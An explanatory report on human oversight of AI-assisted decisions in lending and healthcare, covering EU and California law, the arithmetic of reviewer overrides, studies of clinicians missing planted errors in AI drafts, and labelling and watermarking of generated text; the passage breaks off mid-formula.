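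The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit system in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to meet Article 14. It is less clear whether the bank would have to comply if its supplier kept replacing the language model inside the system.

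### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR already gives people rights against automated decisions, whether or not a language model is involved. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 12 gives the institution one month to respond to such a request, or up to three if the case is complex.

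Institutions can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders who were its customers made the actual decisions.

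The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. The judges were concerned that OQ would otherwise be unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it generally did not know how the score was produced. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

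The judgment classified the agency's score as a decision, but it set no test for how carefully a bank's own staff must review a case. BCG summarises the case more broadly, as a finding that nominally human lending decisions were really automated.

The reasoning could still extend to language models. If a supplier's model recommends refusing an applicant and the bank almost always follows such recommendations, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision, even though an officer had the power to override it. This extension is untested, and it would create a problem for accurate models. Officers would rarely have reason to overrule a model that is nearly always right, so their record would look much like that of officers who approve every recommendation without reading it.

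The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the institution what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need these explanations to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. The July amendments did not postpone Article 86 by name, but they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

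### A physician's decision and a clinician's review

California requires a person to decide whether a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, rather than letting software decide subject to human override. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) regulates utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether treatment requested for a patient is medically necessary. According to BillTrack50's summary, a licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision. Insurers' tools must also consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. AGORA's *California SB 1120* adds that AI may not deny services on grounds of medical necessity.

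The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and also covers insurers' contractors, according to Proskauer's *This new year California imposes guardrails on the use of AI*. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) applies the same standards to AI, algorithms and other software, so an insurer cannot avoid the law by replacing a language model with simpler software.

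Requiring a physician to make each refusal is a stronger safeguard than letting a physician override the system, because no refusal takes effect until the physician decides. But the law sets no minimum time for the decision. If an insurer gives a physician 480 prepared refusals in an eight-hour day, the physician has one minute to review each patient's history.

Federal rules address the same problem through software design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions can stay outside device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA's January 2026 final guidance on clinical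 decision support software explains how the agency applies these conditions.

A language model may have trouble meeting this condition, because any reasons it gives are only more generated text. The software could instead show the guideline passage and the patient's test results, so the doctor can work out whether the drug is suitable without trusting the model's account. But the condition concerns what the software allows a doctor to do, so a product can meet it even if many doctors never open the guideline. Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the FDA opened a new discussion on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

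### When overrides add errors

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer overrides 20 decisions. In 15 of them the model was wrong and the reviewer corrects it. In the other five the model was right and the reviewer introduces an error. The number of errors left is

50 − 15 + 5 = 40

The reviewer has removed a fifth of the errors, and the bank's records show an override rate of 2%. The same rate is compatible with very different results:

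| Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 15 | 60 |

Let e be the model's error rate, o the override rate and p the share of overrides that are right. Right overrides remove a share op of all cases from the errors, and wrong ones add a share o(1 − p). The error rate after review is therefore

R = e − op + o(1 − p) = e − o(2p − 1)

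If p is one half, the last term is zero and the reviewer provides no net benefit, however many decisions they change. If p is below one half, each extra override makes results worse on average. The override rate, o, is the only part of the last term that the bank can read from its logs.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious. If a wrong override is three times as serious as one of the model's errors, the reviewer's five mistakes cancel out the 15 corrections. The formula also assumes that every override changes whether the answer is right, but a nurse may replace one wrong dose with another.

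A reviewer who reduces errors with a weak model can add them with a better one. The reviewer in the example corrects 30% of the model's errors and wrongly changes about 0.5% of its right answers. Suppose the bank installs a model that makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and these rates stay the same. The reviewer will correct three errors but introduce about five, leaving 12 instead of 10. At these rates, review adds errors whenever the model's error rate is below about 1.7%. The bank should then ask the reviewer to check only cases where the model is more likely to be wrong, or give the reviewer better information.

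BCG suggests comparing the rate at which reviewers reject outputs with the error rate found in testing. If the system was wrong 20% of the time in testing and reviewers flag only 5% of its output, they may be rushing or trusting it too much. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers who flag 50 must have missed at least 150 errors. Reviewers who flag 200 could have caught every error or none, so matching rates don't rule out a problem.

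To find p, someone has to determine the right answer in each overridden case, preferably without knowing which answer the model gave. The bank also needs to check a sample of the cases the reviewer accepted. In the original example, 35 errors remain among 980 accepted decisions, so a sample of 100 would contain about three or four.

### Overrides in practice

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Soumik Mandal et al., 2025) examined audit logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. Generative AI drafted a reply to every patient message, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

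Staff may have ignored some drafts without reading them, so the 19.4% figure does not imply an 80% rejection rate. They could start from the draft, write from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The system also generated drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. If the 19.4% is a share of all drafts, staff used one for nearly every reply they sent, but if it is a share of replies, they used one for fewer than one reply in five. Mandal and colleagues call the figure low, which suggests the second meaning, but their summary of the results does not define it.

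The study gives some clues about why staff left drafts unused. Staff preferred concise, informative drafts, with physicians favouring shorter ones and support staff more empathetic ones. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompt, so at least some of the earlier non-use was due to how the drafts were written. A log without reason codes would not separate these cases from corrections of medical errors. Replies went out 6.76% faster with the drafts, even though staff took slightly more steps to handle each message.

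HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) reports a similar figure from an earlier pilot at Stanford, where 162 clinicians used 20% of drafts on average, with no change in the time they spent reading or writing. The scoping review found low use in other pilots too, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. None of these figures measures how many harmful errors the clinicians removed or added.

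Older research measured how often clinicians override drug alerts, in which rule-based software warns a doctor about a prescription, for example because the patient has an allergy. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many hospitals took such figures as a sign of alert fatigue, in which staff see so many unhelpful warnings that they learn to dismiss them all.

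In a 2014 study, Nanji and colleagues measured how often clinicians overrode alerts and, in a sample of outpatient cases, judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. But 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. For every 100 alerts of each type, about six allergy overrides and 69 kidney overrides were inappropriate, a difference a hospital would have missed by looking only at override rates.

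Staff can also use overrides well when a system malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model gives them a risk score, and in some high-risk cases they need a supervisor's approval to override its recommendation. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

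The screeners had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only a generated summary would lack. The study also covers only one county and a numerical score, and fluent text may be harder to doubt than a number that doesn't fit the file. The study shows that people can notice a system's errors in real work, but measuring how many they catch requires trials with known errors.

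### Do oversight duties protect people or institutions?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people generally cannot do this reliably. Green argues that the policies not only fail but also let agencies defend a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the person who oversees it, and so avoid the question of whether to use the system at all.

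Article 14 partly answers this, because it aims human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. Formally, then, a supplier cannot use a human reviewer to excuse an inaccurate model. Institutions may still behave as Green fears. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it.

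The Allegheny findings are a better objection, because people there did respond to the system's errors, but Green's proposal can accommodate them. He would keep human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt it. Allegheny could offer some evidence that its oversight works, while a hospital that knows only how often its nurses edit drafts could not.

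Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In a hospital, the nurse whose name is on an approved letter could be blamed for a dose that the model made up and the automated check missed.

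Regulators hold the institution responsible. The FCA expects senior managers to answer for AI systems, and Article 26 requires the institution to give overseers support and authority, but neither prevents a hospital from disciplining the nurse. Approval would mean little if nobody answered for it, so it is reasonable for a nurse to bear some of the blame if she had the patient's prescription on screen and ten minutes to read the letter. It is much less reasonable if she had 72 seconds and could see only the draft. The hospital's log should therefore record how long she had, what the screen showed her and how many cases were waiting, along with her approval.

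## How many errors reviewers catch

A reviewer can override an error only after noticing it. To measure how often reviewers notice errors, researchers plant known errors in generated text and count how many go uncorrected. In the experiment most similar to the hospital's use of draft letters, physicians failed to correct about two thirds of the planted errors. Researchers have tested several remedies, with modest or inconsistent results.

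### Reading a draft and writing one

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestions too readily, is older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and later work on software that advises doctors. The review describes it as plausible that language models make the bias worse, because fluent prose can convey unwarranted confidence, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

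The bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong suggestion, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Generated drafts make the second mistake easy. Suppose a man writes to his doctor that his calf is swollen and painful after a long flight. A doctor who answers from scratch has to work out what might be wrong, and will probably consider a blood clot. If she instead receives a finished draft about muscle strain, her task is to check what it says. Every sentence may be true, and nothing in the draft prompts her to think of a clot.

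There is some evidence that drafts influence doctors' judgement as well as their wording. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* describes a study in which physicians who worked from drafts agreed more with one another and wrote replies similar in content to the drafts. The researchers suggested that these physicians might be adopting the model's assessment, not just its wording. If a draft is wrong, a second physician who reads it may well repeat the first one's mistake.

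AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review of generated text depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Four planted errors in patient messages

Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

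Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed the errors in 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the sick child.

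Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without any edits, while at least 13 missed each error. At least four physicians therefore edited each flawed draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts every edited draft as a successful review would overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

Asking staff would not reveal the problem either. In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use.

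The study is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. The four errors tested are also too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch. Because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the study cannot show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own replies.

### How much of a draft needs changing

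Reviewers also have to fix drafts that contain no dangerous errors but are too long or miss the point, which leaves less time to look for mistakes. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing using data from a large rural US health system.

The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges in which a clinician had answered a patient's message. They used 144,000 of these to train models, and their test sets contained only 100 to 300 messages each. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, presents 146,000 as the number of conversations analysed.

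The researchers did not watch or time anyone editing. They compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message, using another language model to match the two sentence by sentence. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined them in a score called F1:

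F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has five, with two in common, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.27. The researchers interpret this as a 27% reduction in editing.

That reduction is measured against deleting the whole draft and starting again. To turn the ten-sentence draft into her own five-sentence reply, the clinician deletes eight sentences and writes three, which makes 11 changes. Deleting all ten and writing five would take 15 changes, and 11 is 27% fewer. But a clinician with no draft would only write five sentences, so the draft saves her time only if she can read it and delete eight sentences faster than she could write two.

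The best result was 0.26, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained the features of a good reply. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Competent clinicians also answer the same message differently, so a low score doesn't mean that most of a draft is wrong. These results come from partly synthetic messages. On a set of real messages, the three smaller models averaged no more than 0.14 with any method tested.

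The content of the drafts is more relevant to safety. Without special training or guidance, the smaller models produced drafts of which only 2% contained a question about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and 89% contained a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The drafted reply was that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

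A reviewer who looks only for false statements could easily approve the advice about diet. Further training can improve drafts before review. A method that Seegmiller and colleagues built around the features of good replies raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms from 2% to 29%.

Dartmouth's announcement warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would have spent writing replies. The study gives reasons to suspect this but did not measure editing time, which the announcement leaves to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. Evidence from working hospitals is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians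 felt that drafts made their work easier.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a controlled trial to measure how much wrong suggestions affect doctors' judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which compared doctors who received wrong suggestions with doctors who didn't. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output.

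Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians got suggestions without errors, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

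These averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion affects a physician who reads it. They include the three vignettes for which both groups received sound suggestions. They also include participants who didn't consult ChatGPT; only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians' training evidently did not protect them fully. But everyone in the trial was trained, so the results don't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

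Experience seems to partly protect reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, while very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

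### Is it the machine or the wrong advice?

One objection to the 2025 trial is that wrong information from any source would lower diagnostic scores. A doctor who gets a bad suggestion from a colleague or a textbook may do just as badly. If so, the trial measured how easily wrong advice misleads people, and its results provide little evidence that they defer more to machines than to other sources.

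The mammogram experiment does not resolve this objection, because its radiologists believed that all the suggestions came from AI. People also miss planted errors in other kinds of review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

To test whether physicians are swayed more by ChatGPT than by a person, the trial would need a group who receive the same wrong suggestions but believe that an experienced colleague wrote them. If their scores fall as far as those of physicians who believe the suggestions came from ChatGPT, then ChatGPT has no special influence. If they fall less, the difference is a measure of automation bias.

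The comparison group in Lahore received correct suggestions, which probably raised its scores. Measuring whether the flawed model was worse than no model would require a group that received no suggestions. If physicians on their own would have scored about 73%, a model that was wrong half the time left the other group no worse off overall than having no model, but if they would have scored 80%, it harmed their performance.

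Which remedy a hospital should choose depends on which explanation is right. If staff trust machines too much, a reminder of how often the model is wrong might help. If any ready-made answer would sway them as much, the hospital would do better to have staff think about the case before seeing an answer.

### A traffic light for doubtful suggestions

The Lahore group's next trial tested a reminder combined with a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six vignettes. The physicians could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the 2025 trial, both groups were offered the same suggestions. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests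 and, for each suggestion, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and orange if it was at or above that figure but below 100%. It was green only if the models agreed completely, and even then the physician saw a standard warning to be careful.

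Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or close to zero. The score includes points for reasoning and next steps, and up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis, so the gain does not mean that physicians caught 7.6% more errors. Because the same physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the light, the trial cannot show which signal helped.

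The main concern is that a physician could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which happens if all three of the other models agree with it. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so those models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. In daily use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of every 100 wrong drafts without a light. With a light, she catches 60% of the errors marked red or orange but only 10% of those marked green, because green reassures her. She then catches 50 errors if the light flags 80 of the 100, but only 30 if it flags 40, which is fewer than she would catch without it. With these invented figures, the light does harm whenever it flags fewer than half of the errors. The trial's average result does not show how much a false green light reassures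 physicians, and a hospital would need to know this before relying on one.

A false red light can also do damage, by leading a physician to abandon a correct suggestion or waste time investigating it.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the model's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier findings that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions.

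Before the software shows a nurse the draft, a hospital could have her note the most serious possible cause and the question she would ask the patient. In the example of the swollen calf, she might write "clot?" and then notice that the draft does not mention one. Her note helps her catch omissions because she can compare the draft with it.

If the step adds two minutes to each ten-minute review, a reviewer can handle 40 drafts a day instead of 48. If the hospital requires it only for messages that report new symptoms, and those make up a fifth of the total, she can still handle about 46.

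Forcing people to think does not always work, however. A reviewer can fill in a required box without thinking. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three methods of forcing participants to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

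### Making reviewers answer questions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a different kind of forced thinking outside medicine. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed AI-generated work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, they saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted one error in each of three tasks, for example by leaving out an essential step.

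One group received no questions. Another had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and a third had to work out what would change if a step were different. The last group did both. The researchers then checked whether each person had identified the planted error in their written feedback.

People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one. None of the three exercises did significantly better than no questions, so the paper's claim that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than its results support. After adjusting for the tasks and participants' traits, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback, the reverse of the raw figures.

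Participants also found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that got them did worst. An institution that chooses exercises by asking staff which they prefer could therefore pick the wrong one.

Forced justification requires a reviewer to write down why a draft is acceptable. But a reviewer can write "consistent with the patient's record" in seconds without opening the record. A request for a specific fact, such as the dose on the current prescription, is harder to answer without looking.

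### Explanations and highlighted claims

*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that a model's explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently.

The form of the explanation also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with scans. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy the most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

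Step-by-step reasoning helped less in a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. When a model gave a biased answer, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers poorly, but this was evidently not enough to correct for them. One confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,000, so the study gives little idea of the size of the effect. Radiologists could perhaps check each step against a scan, whereas a physician who has never seen a rare disease may have no easy way to check the reasoning.

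If explanations are useful because they make checking easier, highlighting factual claims and linking each one to its source should help too. A nurse could click on a dose and see the prescription. In Biro's experiment, this might have exposed the misspelt drug and the outdated vaccine advice, if the linked guidance was current. It would have helped much less with the blood clot or the sick child, because those drafts left out the necessary statements. Highlighting the worrying symptoms in the patient's message would make more sense in those cases.

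### Limits on volume

Biro and colleagues suggest that overworked physicians may adopt any technology that seems likely to ease their workload. An institution can cap the number of drafts a reviewer handles each day, which would at least prevent the extreme case of a reviewer having only a minute or so per file.

Extra time alone is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in the 2025 Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, more than many reviewers get, and wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. A cap also doesn't reduce the draft's influence on reviewers. It would probably work better combined with a step that uses the extra minutes, such as recording an independent view.

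### From planted errors to rare ones

These experiments contained far more errors than an institution would tolerate in daily work. By comparison, 2% of drafts contain a harmful error in the hypothetical hospital from the earlier examples.

| Task | Reviewers | Wrong drafts or suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 (24%) |
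| Diagnosis, 2025 trial | 22 physicians who received errors | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, 2026 trial | 72 physicians | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Writing tasks | 214 online participants | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Invented hospital's letters | Nurses | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |

Rare errors are probably harder to catch. Biro and colleagues note that people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable, and suspect that the 14 sound drafts in their experiment had already made physicians less vigilant. A nurse who reads 48 letters a day at the invented hospital would see about one harmful error a day, or one every two or three days if an automated check screened the letters first.

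She also sees little reward for reading carefully. If she approved every letter unread, she would be right 98% of the time, whereas a physician in the flawed group of the 2025 trial who accepted every suggestion would have been right half the time. If reading a letter takes five minutes and she catches 35% of the errors, she catches one for every 12 hours of reading. With a more accurate model, errors would be rarer and she would have to read even longer to catch each one.

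Warning signals are also correct less often when errors are rare. Suppose a light flags 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. If half of the suggestions are wrong, as in the Lahore trials, eight out of nine warnings are justified. At the invented hospital, 1,000 letters would produce 16 justified warnings and 98 false ones. Staff who learn that about six in seven warnings are false may start ignoring them. A trial with errors in three of six cases would not reveal this problem.

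Real reviewers might do better than participants in a simulation. A doctor may know the patient, can consult the full record or make a phone call, and has more reason to be careful when someone could be hurt. The Allegheny County screeners, who noticed when their software displayed wrong scores, had this kind of additional information. But people who know that researchers are studying them may take more care than usual. None of the experiments shows the net effect of these influences.

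Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Researchers plant clear errors so that they can score the answers, while many real drafts contain debatable advice or omit something that only some clinicians would include. The low agreement between clinicians in the Dartmouth data suggests that such cases are common. The rates at which physicians catch errors also may not apply to a bank's credit officers, who check against different documents and look for different mistakes.

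Biro's result is still a more realistic starting point than assuming that a reviewer will catch nearly everything. But a hospital should not count on reviewers to catch at least a third of errors. If nurses caught only 10% of errors instead of 35% because errors were rare, 72 of the 80 errors that reach them would get through instead of 52. The approval records would look the same, because every letter would still carry a signature.

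## Marking text as machine-generated or human-approved

A status label can show whether a model wrote a text, who changed it and who accepted it. It doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed the text, because a nurse who studied a letter for ten minutes and a nurse who glanced at it leave the same signature. The European Union and California now require some labels of this kind. Both laws cover less text than people often assume and let an institution omit the label once a person has reviewed the text.

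### What a status label has to record

Generating, editing and approving a text are separate steps. If a hospital uses one label, such as "AI-assisted", for all three, readers cannot tell whether anyone checked the text. A full record gives the text's current status, the name and role of each person who edited or approved it, and the time of each step. It also gives the model version and the sources the model received. If the hospital later finds a fault in that version or withdraws one of those sources, it can look up which texts to check again.

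Take the patient who asked whether to stop her blood thinner before a tooth extraction. Her reply might go through these states (the details are invented):

| Time | Event | Status | Added to the audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | The model writes a draft | AI draft, not reviewed | Model version, prompt, prescription list, dental guideline version 4, full text |
| 09:03 | An automated check passes the draft | AI draft, not reviewed | Version of the check and its result |
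| 09:15 | A nurse deletes the advice to stop the tablets | AI draft, edited, not approved | Her name, both versions, her reason |
| 09:19 | She approves the new text | AI draft, edited and approved by Ana Ruiz, nurse | The exact text, the documents she opened, the time she spent |
| 09:20 | The software sends the reply | Unchanged | The recipient and the label she saw |

Passing the automated check doesn't change the text's status, because the check is not a human review. Editing and approval are separate steps because a nurse might correct one sentence and leave the rest for a doctor to judge.

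The patient needs only part of this record. It helps her to know that a model drafted the reply, that Ana Ruiz approved it and how to reach someone with a question. The model version would mean nothing to her, but the hospital needs it.

It is harder to decide when a text counts as machine-generated. A model may have corrected two commas in a letter the nurse wrote, or the nurse may have kept two words of the model's draft. A hospital could adopt the distinction in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which treat spelling corrections, minor polishing and translation as too slight to need a mark, but require one for generated summaries and for rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

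### What copying and later editing destroy

Suppose the patient shows the reply to her dentist, and a receptionist copies one sentence into the dental record: "Continue the tablets as normal." The receptionist does not copy the label at the foot of the message. The dentist sees an instruction from the hospital but cannot tell that a model drafted it, which guideline it came from or who approved it. If the hospital finds a mistake in the guideline, it can write to the patient, but it does not know that the dental record contains a copy.

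If the dentist quotes the sentence in a letter to the hospital, the hospital's software may retrieve both the letter and the original reply when the patient next writes. The model then receives two documents that agree because one quotes the other, and an automated check for support in the sources would count both documents as support. Without a label, neither the software nor a nurse can easily tell that the sentence in both documents comes from one generated draft.

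The hospital can reduce the problem by attaching the label and an identifier whenever its software copies a passage, so that staff can find the original entry. It can also have the retrieval software flag generated text or leave it out. Neither measure helps when someone retypes a sentence or copies it from a printed letter.

When someone edits a text after approval, its label stays but is no longer true. Suppose a clerk asks an AI tool to shorten the reply before resending it the next day. The tool drops the sentence telling the patient to phone at once if the bleeding does not stop. The label still names Ana Ruiz as the approver, but she did not approve the shortened version.

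Software can detect edits made after approval by storing a hash of the approved text, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. Before sending the reply, the software recalculates the hash. If it differs from the stored one, the software changes the status back to "edited, not approved" and a reviewer has to look again. Correcting a comma changes the hash just as deleting a warning does, so staff spend some time reviewing harmless changes.

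### Labels, marks and audit trails

A visible label informs the reader. The audit trail lets the institution and its regulator reconstruct what happened. A machine-readable mark (a hidden signal or metadata) lets software recognise generated content, even at other organisations without access to the audit trail.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its contents. The supplier can sign it digitally to make tampering detectable. In June 2026 the European Commission published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, drafted by independent experts. According to *The transparency of AI-generated content* (Lomba and Roldão, 2026), the Code recommends recording in the metadata the names of the AI system and its supplier, the time, the model version and the type of operation.

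Those fields overlap with the hospital's audit trail but leave out the person who approved the text. The omission is partly deliberate, because the European Commission advises suppliers not to process information about a text's creator for the purpose of marking it. Such a mark can therefore show that a model generated the reply, but the hospital has to record Ana Ruiz's approval elsewhere.

Metadata is also attached to the file, so a letter saved as a PDF can carry it, but it is lost when someone pastes a sentence from the letter into a patient's record. The Code normally calls for suppliers to combine at least two kinds of mark. Lomba and Roldão explain that it allows a single kind for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

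### Why marks on short or edited text are weak

For free-form text, the main option is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known version in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to select part of the vocabulary, and makes the tokens in that part more likely. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured parts and calculate

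z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

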